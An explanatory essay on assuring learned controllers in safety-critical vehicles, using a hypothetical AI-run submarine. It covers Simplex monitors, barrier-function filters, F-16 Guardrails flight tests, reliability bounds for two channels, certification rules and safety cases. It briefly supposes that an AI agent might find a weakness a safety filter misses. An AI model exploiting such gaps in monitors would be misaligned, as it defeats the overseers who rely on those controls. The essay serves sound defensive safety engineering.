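Engineers can use a proof for part of the submarine and tests for the rest. Suppose tests show, with 95% confidence, that the sonar's distance error exceeds 50 metres on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches to an obstacle. The same bound applies to collisions caused by sonar and propulsion if the propulsion proof is sound, its model of the vessel is accurate, and the obstacles at sea resemble those in the tests. A stronger proof for propulsion wouldn't lower that figure, because the remaining risk comes from the sonar.

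## Can a simple monitor limit a complex controller?

Engineers can verify a small controller, but not a single network that runs a whole submarine. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller normally drives the vehicle while a runtime monitor tracks the vehicle's state. Near a safety limit, a switch hands control to a simple, verified fallback controller. Bansal and colleagues credit the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. Nuclear protection systems are similar, but they usually shut the plant down instead of continuing to run it.

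With this design, engineers have to prove that the monitor hands over control early enough, that the switch works, and that the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from any state in which it might take over. They don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. If it is often wrong, the vehicle may be useless but should still be safe.

The proof covers only the hazards that the monitor checks. Automatic emergency braking in cars, for example, is a simple monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

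### When must the monitor act?

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still stop the vehicle before it reaches the obstacle. Waiting until the obstacle is 20 metres away is too late, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

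Delays add to this distance. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle covers another 5 metres, so the monitor must act at 30 metres. Even that may be too late, because the complex controller could be accelerating the vehicle when the monitor intervenes. If the vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the delay, it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 30.25 metres to stop, or 35.5 metres in total. Engineers have to use 35.5 metres if nothing else limits the complex controller's acceleration.

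### Correcting commands gradually

A switch does not override the complex controller until the last moment, then brakes hard. Wang and colleagues explain that this restricts the controller least in principle, but can make the vehicle move erratically if the controller keeps driving it towards the limit.

A safety filter can instead correct each command by just enough to keep the vehicle safe. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive when the vehicle's state *x* is in the safe region and negative outside it. Every command *u* must satisfy:

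ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly, but at the limit it can't fall any further because the right-hand side is zero.

The filter then applies the smallest-correction rule. Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, it chooses the one closest to the command that the complex controller requested:

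minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

For the braking vehicle, *h* can be *d* − *v*²/4, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If *u* is the acceleration and α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the condition simplifies to *u* ≤ *h*/*v* − 2. The table shows what happens at 10 metres per second if the complex controller requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command the filter sends |
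|---|---|---|---|
| 65 metres | 40 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 45 metres | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 metres | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 25 metres | 0 | −2 | −2 (full braking) |

Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues write that no universal formula exists and that actuator limits complicate the design. The distance to the obstacle would not work by itself, because it is still positive at 10 metres, when the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

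The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If worn brakes deliver only 1.6 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts braking 25 metres away hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that adapts to such differences. During flight, a neural network learns how the vehicle's motion departs from the model. A statistical method estimates how wrong the network might be, and the filter keeps a larger margin when the estimated error is large. The researchers tested it on a 38-gram drone that flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The filter's guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and it assumes that the vehicle's motion changes smoothly.

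### Flights on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that has also carried AI agents. The aircraft made five flights in September 2024 with a human pilot, who tried to break the filter's limits.

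Guardrails does not use the smallest-correction rule. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as *h*. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

λ rises from close to zero far from a limit, where the pilot has almost full control, to 1 at the limit, where the filter uses only the backup command. The constant β determines how close to the limit the filter begins to intervene. Blending the two commands takes less computation than searching for the smallest correction, which matters for a vehicle with complicated motion.

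| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced gently near them |
| A boundary on the map | Tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft stayed inside |
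| Boundary, floor and g-limits together | Tried to break them repeatedly for 10 minutes | The boundary and floor held, with slight overshoots in g |

The researchers counted all 14 tests as successes, which is encouraging, particularly because the pilot was trying to defeat the filter. However, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% on similar tests. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters, so independent tests would be useful. The tests do not show how an AI agent would interact with the filter, and it might find a weakness that the pilot didn't try to exploit.

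The overshoots in g occurred because Guardrails limited the commanded force, and its model of the delay between command and response was too simple. Singletary and colleagues say an extra margin could prevent the overshoots. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but would also take more control away from the pilot.

Their model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind and changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly during some tests, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this. A filter can keep altitude, position and g within limits while the aircraft becomes unsafe in a way the filter doesn't check.

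Combining several limits was simple because one manoeuvre could satisfy them all. Guardrails used the smallest of the margins as *h*, and a level turn kept the aircraft away from the boundary without crossing the floor or ceiling. In one test, the pilot pulled up hard at the altitude floor, and the filter allowed the pull-up but capped it at 4 g. This worked because 4 g was enough to avoid the floor. If it had taken 5 g, the aircraft would have had to break either the altitude limit or the g limit.

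### A monitor that brakes too often

A monitor that is too cautious can make a vehicle impractical. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, triggered an emergency stop whenever the learned model missed an obstacle that the laser detector flagged as dangerous. The detector could not determine which lane an obstacle was in, so the car sometimes stopped for obstacles that were not in its way.

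Synergistic Simplex, the design by Bansal and colleagues, lets the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can use the learned model's estimate of the lane markings, so that the car merely eases off the throttle when an obstacle is in the next lane. It can also send the learned planner the constraint that a proposed action would break, and request another plan before overriding the planner.

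The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator. They recorded the learned model's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate the model failing to detect it. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
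| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, sending the safety constraints to a planner let the car complete 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. The researchers did not test both kinds of communication together. Their driving tests took place in clear weather without traffic, and the design assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors, working brakes and correct lane detection. The laser took only two readings per second, so a car at 10 metres per second would move 5 metres between them.

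The assumption about lane detection is the most questionable. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway, so using that information does not weaken the guarantee. Their proof also requires that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. But in their experiment one model produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so a single distorted input could make both wrong.

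The extra information in Synergistic Simplex makes the car more useful but the safety layer less independent. Suppose wrong lane markings alone make the plan unsafe 20% of the time, a missed obstacle makes it unsafe 90% of the time, and wrong lane markings mislead the Synergistic Simplex safety layer 50% of the time. By the paper's own formulas, if the model gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the plan is unsafe 92% of the time without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex, and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

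### How likely are both channels to fail?

As Eckhardt and Lee showed, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two redundant programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a different pair of probabilities that engineers can multiply. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. The result is:

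P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If B is perfect, A and B can't fail together. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Both therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Engineers can multiply the probabilities of these two conditions because B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, so a situation that makes A fail can't change it.

For example, suppose the submarine's learned controller gives a dangerous command on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the fallback channel is imperfect. The probability that both fail on a given occasion is then at most 1 in 100,000.

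The result holds only if each channel can bring the system to a safe state without the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues emphasise in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that channel B must also be simple enough for perfection to be plausible. A learned fallback would not qualify, because its probability of imperfection is close to 1, so the bound would be no better than channel A's failure rate.

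Engineers also have to estimate the two probabilities, and Littlewood and Rushby warn that dependence can return through those estimates. Suppose there is an even chance that the requirements for both channels are good or poor:

| Requirements | P(A fails) | P(B is imperfect) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Poor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

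The correct bound is the average of the products, about 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the averages instead gives about 1 in 3,900, about half that. Littlewood and Rushby show that under plausible assumptions, engineers can account for this difference with three estimates instead of two.

They also extend their analysis to channels that act when they shouldn't. A monitor's false alarm can cause an accident while the complex controller is working properly. If the submarine's monitor wrongly detected the seabed and ordered an emergency ascent, the vessel could hit a ship above it, and a more reliable learned controller would not reduce that risk.

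### Shared sensors and power

Even a perfect program can give a dangerous command if its sensor is wrong. Suppose the learned controller and the fallback channel both use one depth gauge, and its reading is wrong enough to defeat them both on 1 in 10,000 occasions. Engineers have to add this to the bound:

1 in 100,000 + 1 in 10,000 = 11 in 100,000

The shared gauge makes the bound 11 times higher, no matter how good the programs are. A shared power supply can have the same effect, as the space station's single power-off line did in 2007.

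Shared perception is harder to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish monitors that rely on learned perception from those that don't. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, so a monitor for that limit needs no learned component. But if a monitor checks a car's plan against a learned model's map of the road, it can't reject the plan for hitting a pedestrian the model failed to detect.

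The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 shows how perception can fail even after the sensors have detected something. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same predicted path would probably not have prevented the collision.

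A monitor with its own simple sensor is more independent but cruder. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a learned model recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the simple monitor detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. They suggest a middle layer, which could use its own learned perception to change lanes early. Engineers would not have to prove that this layer always works, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare and the simple monitor would still provide the guarantee.

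### Functions with different safe states

On the submarine, the weapons can safely stop but the air supply can't, so each function needs its own fallback action.

| Function | What a fallback could do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Block arming and launch | A switch that the learned controller cannot operate |
| Atmosphere control | Keep the oxygen supply, scrubbers and fans running by simple rules | Power and its own gas sensors |
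| Propulsion | Stop, reverse or keep moving, depending on the surroundings | Independent readings of depth, speed and distance |
| Sonar | Warn of nearby objects without identifying them | A conventional detector and, usually, a lower speed |

The blending that Singletary and colleagues used works for throttle or roll, where a command can take any value in a range. It is unsuitable for functions with no intermediate setting, such as launching a torpedo.

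The designers also have to decide how much control to take away when a monitor intervenes. If the learned controller orders too much speed near the seabed, the designers could have only its propulsion commands replaced, which would let the crew keep the full sonar. But the controller may have ordered that speed because it misjudged the vessel's depth, and that mistake could affect its other commands. Replacing all four functions removes this danger, but the crew loses the full sonar when they may need it most.

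A reasonable compromise would be to block the weapons whenever any monitor intervenes, which has little downside outside combat, and to switch the other functions to their fallbacks depending on what caused the intervention. Each function could then be under either the learned controller or its fallback, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Engineers would have to check that the vessel is safe in every combination the design allows and during the changeovers between them.

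### When two monitors need the same power

Monitors that are each correct can still make demands that the vehicle can't meet. Suppose the submarine has 10 megawatts (MW) available. The propulsion monitor demands 8 MW for reverse thrust to avoid a collision, while the atmosphere monitor reserves 3 MW for the air supply. Together they need 11 MW. In the terms of the smallest-correction rule, the three conditions are:

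propulsion ≥ 8, atmosphere ≥ 3, propulsion + atmosphere ≤ 10

No command satisfies all three, so the rule cannot select one. Engineers could have proved that each monitor works on its own and still not discovered the conflict.

One remedy is to set priorities. At the 5 metres per second assumed in the propulsion proof, the submarine takes 100 seconds to stop. Giving propulsion its full 8 MW would leave atmosphere control with 2 MW during the stop, which would normally be harmless because air quality changes slowly. But a fixed priority could be dangerous in a fire, when smoke may threaten the crew within minutes. A faulty propulsion monitor could also raise repeated false alarms and keep taking power from atmosphere control. The priority would therefore need a time limit and an exception for smoke or bad air.

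Alternatively, designers could reserve 3 MW for atmosphere control at all times and design the propulsion monitor to work with the remaining 7 MW. If the braking force falls in proportion to the power, the submarine's stopping distance grows from 250 to 286 metres. It had 50 metres to spare in the propulsion proof, so it would still stop with about 14 metres left.

The reserve also has to allow for equipment failures. If a generator fault cuts the supply to 9 MW, propulsion gets only 6 MW and the stopping distance grows to 333 metres. After accounting for the sonar error and the 10-second delay, the proof allows only 300 metres for stopping, so the submarine could hit the obstacle. To prevent this, it would have to slow to about 4.7 metres per second as soon as the supply dropped, before any obstacle appeared. The propulsion monitor therefore needs a reading of the available power, even if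 it shares nothing else with atmosphere control.

A third remedy is to give each function its own fallback controller, sensors and emergency power. A separate battery for atmosphere control would have to supply 3 MW for 100 seconds, or about 83 kilowatt-hours, to cover the whole emergency stop. Propulsion could then use its full 8 MW. The extra equipment takes up space and adds weight, and the crew has to keep the battery charged and tested. This remedy restores part of a federated architecture, though only for the equipment the vessel needs in an emergency.

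| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Needs little extra equipment | The order may be wrong in an unexpected emergency |
| Reserved margins | Prevents the conflict before an emergency starts | Limits performance, and a power failure can use up the reserve |
| Separate fallbacks | One function's emergency does not take power from another | Adds weight, cost and maintenance |

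A separate fallback is probably justified for atmosphere control because the crew can't survive long without it. A reserved margin suits propulsion, since the submarine can slow down in advance when its power falls. Conflicts that extra power can't resolve still need priorities. In a fire, for example, the atmosphere fallback might run fans that feed the flames, even with a full battery and accurate gas readings. Someone has to decide beforehand which compartments lose ventilation and how the crew can override that choice.

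## What must a developer show to win approval?

A developer must give an authority convincing evidence that a fallback controller works as claimed. At the end of 2026, civil aviation has no finished rules for approving a learned controller. Europe's AI rules for aviation are still proposals, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides project by project what evidence is sufficient.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that general safety regulations already require any aircraft system to do its intended job without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Developers have difficulty producing evidence that a neural network meets this requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that developers of ordinary software trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but can't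 do this with the numbers inside a neural network. The standard measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised is also uninformative, because every input exercises every unit of a network to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

### Europe's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act, the EU's general AI law. The rules would set standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

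EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to the role that people play. The submarine examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example on the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts sonar recordings after a patrol |
| 1 | Supports a person's decision | Suggests a label for a sonar contact |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Adjusts the shaft speed while an officer supervises |
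| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Runs the air supply unattended |

The November proposal covers level 1 systems, which assist people, and level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A concept paper sets out what EASA expects but is not binding.

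A failure can do serious harm even at a low level. Suggesting a label for a contact is only level 1, but a wrong label can kill people if the captain fires because of it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover.

Until the rules are final, EASA handles early applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept only models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and would accept none at software levels A or B, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

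EASA calls the main evidence it expects "learning assurance." Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. They must document where the data came from, show that the data represent the conditions of use, and keep records that let an auditor trace how they produced each version of the model.

EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model might do on new inputs. A simple way to calculate one uses *n* independent examples that the developers kept out of training. With 95% confidence:

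true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

If a sonar model mislabels 1% of 10,000 such recordings, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Cutting that margin of about 1.2 percentage points to a tenth would take 100 times as many recordings. The limit applies only to vessels and waters like those in the recordings, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar type of ship.

### An industry standard that stops at level C

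Regulators usually leave the detail of software development to industry standards such as DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would add a development cycle for the data and the trained model to the one engineers already follow for the rest of the system. Developers would also have to check that the model performs on the aircraft's computer as it did in training.

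The first edition of the standard will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment assigns the model a level above C, the level for major failures. The two bodies had aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its AI working group, still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December. The group plans to report by mid-2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

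This limit affects integrated designs more than separate ones. On the submarine, a separate model that only warned of worn pumps might fit within level C. If the same network also controlled the weapons and the air supply, all of it would need level A because its most dangerous functions do, so the standard would not cover any of it, including the pump warnings.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

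The FAA prefers to learn from real projects before writing general rules. An applicant proposes how it will show that a novel system is safe, and the applicant and the FAA record their agreement in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company chose a function at level D, below level C, because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

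Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. This is a modest precedent for certifying a neural network. It gives little guidance on a network whose commands move the elevators, because no pilot could reject those commands first.

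The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's first approvals will cover only fixed models. In its roadmap, the FAA insists that a system's designer is responsible for its behaviour. It also advises against describing AI as a colleague, because pilots might then expect it to fail the way a person does.

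The FAA has doubts about ARP6983, which concentrates on how developers work. It prefers measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because a careful process can still produce a bad model and measurements cover only the situations that someone measured.

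If the two regulators settle on different evidence, manufacturers will have to do some of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that the cost could keep useful AI out of aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the concern about cost is also shared outside industry. In the NASA presentation *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) says that the lack of accepted methods makes such systems uneconomical to develop.

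| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | Effect on a developer now |
|---|---|---|
| General aircraft safety regulations | Binding | The system must meet them with or without AI |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties that start in stages | EASA is converting its requirements into aviation rules |
| EASA's rules of November 2025 | Proposed | None yet, but they indicate what evidence EASA will want |
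| EASA's concept paper of June 2026 | Draft guidance | A basis for early discussions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | None until regulators accept a final version |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Sets priorities; issue papers settle individual projects |

### Weapons and crewed spacecraft

Aviation certification assumes that a vehicle should harm no one, so it can't settle when a weapon may fire. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, including testing and human judgement over the use of force. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework that would help the department field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. Like a safety case, the framework relies on claims about the system.

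For the submarine's weapons, a developer would need separate evidence that no torpedo leaves without an order and that the captain has enough independent information to exercise judgement. Tests of the launch circuit could show only the first.

NASA requires that the crew or ground controllers of a crewed spacecraft be able to monitor and control the system where this is necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The same requirement would suit the submarine's other functions. Separate gas meters and valves could satisfy it for cabin air, but the designers would need an automatic fallback as well as a manual control for a collision seconds away.

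### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the crew will have breathable air", and divides it into narrower claims until test results, proofs or inspections can support each one directly. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) describes goal structuring notation, a widely used way of drawing these arguments that also records the assumptions behind each claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, applies the safety case approach to the whole system. Covering the whole system matters for integration because parts that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination.

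Developers traditionally wrote one safety case for one fixed design. This works poorly for integrated architectures, which can run the same programs on different computers. Ten programs that can each run on any of five computers have 5¹⁰ possible arrangements, or almost 10 million. Bate and Kelly say that justifying every arrangement would be prohibitively expensive in all but the smallest systems, and approving only one would lose the flexibility that made integration attractive.

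They propose a modular safety case, with a separate argument for each part of the system. When one argument depends on another, developers state the claim it needs and the module that must support that claim. On the submarine, the propulsion module would contain the proof that the vessel can stop in time. In that proof, developers would cite the sonar module as support for the 50-metre accuracy guarantee.

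A modular safety case depends on the system's architecture. Bate and Kelly say designers must establish properties such as independence between components before they can separate the arguments. If one network ran everything, the modules for propulsion, sonar, weapons and air would all depend on the claim that it behaves correctly. New evidence against that claim would undermine all four modules together, so the safety case would have its own common-cause failure despite its modular structure.

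### The argument for the submarine

The top-level claim might be that the submarine is safe enough to carry its crew on patrols within stated limits of depth, speed and location. The table sketches the main supporting claims, assuming the designers have added the fallbacks and the weapons switch described earlier.

| Claim | Evidence a developer could offer | Can current methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
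| No torpedo launches without a human order | Tests and analysis of a switch that the model cannot operate | Yes |
| The air stays breathable if the model fails | Review and tests of a simple fallback with its own sensors and battery | Yes |
| The vessel stops in time for an obstacle | A proof for propulsion, plus tests of a simple distance sensor | Yes, in conditions like those tested |
| No shared cause disables the model and the fallbacks together | Inspection of power, wiring, software and compartments | Partly, because analysts can miss a cause |
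| The model identifies unfamiliar vessels correctly | Tests on known types | No |
| No combination of modes makes the functions interfere dangerously inside the model | Tests of selected combinations | No |
| The model behaves at sea as it did in tests | Recorded voyages and shadow mode | No, for situations that its own commands create |

The unsupported claims all concern what happens inside the learned model. More testing would make them more plausible, but no practical amount would cover every vessel or combination of modes. Restricting patrols to familiar waters would not fully solve the problem of untested vessels, because the submarine would still need to recognise when it had met something new. The National Academies report explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can represent a new type of object almost exactly like a known one and fail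 to recognise it as new.

A developer could instead redesign the submarine so that the safety case no longer needs an unsupported claim. For example, if the captain must identify a target by independent means before firing, safety depends less on the model's label. But the developer then has to show that the independent means work, and that captains will use them even when short of time rather than accept the label.

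### How retraining can undo an approval

An approval applies to a particular version of a system. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a developer who moves an unchanged model to different hardware still needs to analyze which evidence to produce again. Retraining is a larger change because it alters the model itself.

When programmers change one rule in ordinary software, they can use the links between code and requirements to work out what else to check. A retrained network has no such links, so a developer who retrained the submarine's shared layers to improve the sonar would also have to reopen the safety arguments for propulsion, weapons and air. With separate models, a modular safety case could limit the work to sonar and the functions that use its guarantees.

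Repeating the tests for each update can take so long that the update is not worth making. Suppose the authority requires 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours. That takes 300,000 failure-free hours of testing by the 3/*n* rule. Ten hardware test rigs running continuously would need almost three and a half years for each new version.

Refusing to retrain a model is not safe either, because the model would keep its approval while the world it was trained on changed. The National Academies report argues that systems in open environments will keep encountering new kinds of objects, and that developers must collect data on them, retrain the perception model and adjust the controls to match. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that researchers are still developing methods for deciding what developers must prove about a retrained model.

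### Assure the model or confine it?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to show that a model is safe or put it where its failures can do little harm. AMLAS, a method from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, takes the first approach, guiding developers through six stages of building a model and assembling evidence that it is safe enough for its role. EASA's learning assurance has a similar aim.

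In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue for confining the model rather than assuring it. Their main objection to assurance is that testing can't provide enough confidence in the model, so developers have to restrict it enough to analyse it, which may remove the abilities that made it worth using. Conventional equipment can often handle safety instead. In a car, they suggest, a learned model could make cruise control smoother while radar and simple rules prevented collisions.

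They describe two ways to add AI to an existing plant:

- If the plant already has an independent safety system, the AI can take over ordinary control. A monitor watches the state of the plant and returns control to the old software when necessary. The developer mainly has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system.
- If the old control software also provided the safety, it becomes the fallback controller in a Simplex architecture. Besides the usual evidence for the monitor and the fallback, the developer has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail.

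Neither argument relies on how the AI works, so Winther and Fredriksen say the AI could even keep learning in service. This would remove much of the reapproval burden, but it goes well beyond what the FAA plans to accept at first.

They describe a misbehaving AI in the first arrangement as a problem of reliability, not safety, since the safety system would step in. That is true only if the safety system rarely has to step in. Suppose it fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is triggered. If the old controller triggered it once a year, an accident would occur about once in 1,000 years. If the AI triggered it every month, an accident would occur about once in 83 years. The monitor therefore has to keep these triggers rare, and the developer needs evidence that it does.

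Confinement also requires a simple safety function that can do the job. For steering, Winther and Fredriksen suggest a cable under the road that a car could follow with a few lines of code, but this would protect cars only on roads with a cable. Where safety depends on a judgement that no simple device can make, such as identifying a warship, the developer has to assure the model, leave the decision to a person with independent information, or give up the function.

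Regulators already combine the two approaches. EASA and ARP6983 ask for evidence about the model, but keep the model out of the most dangerous roles while that evidence is weak. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool needs its own approval if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone checks the output fully and independently.

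Placing a model inside a larger system does not by itself count as confinement. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that neither regulator relaxes its demands when a network is just one of many components. On the submarine, a developer could reasonably seek approval for a learned model that proposes shaft speeds within limits enforced by a separate monitor. Giving the same model direct control of the air supply and the torpedoes would remove the independence that the approval depended on.
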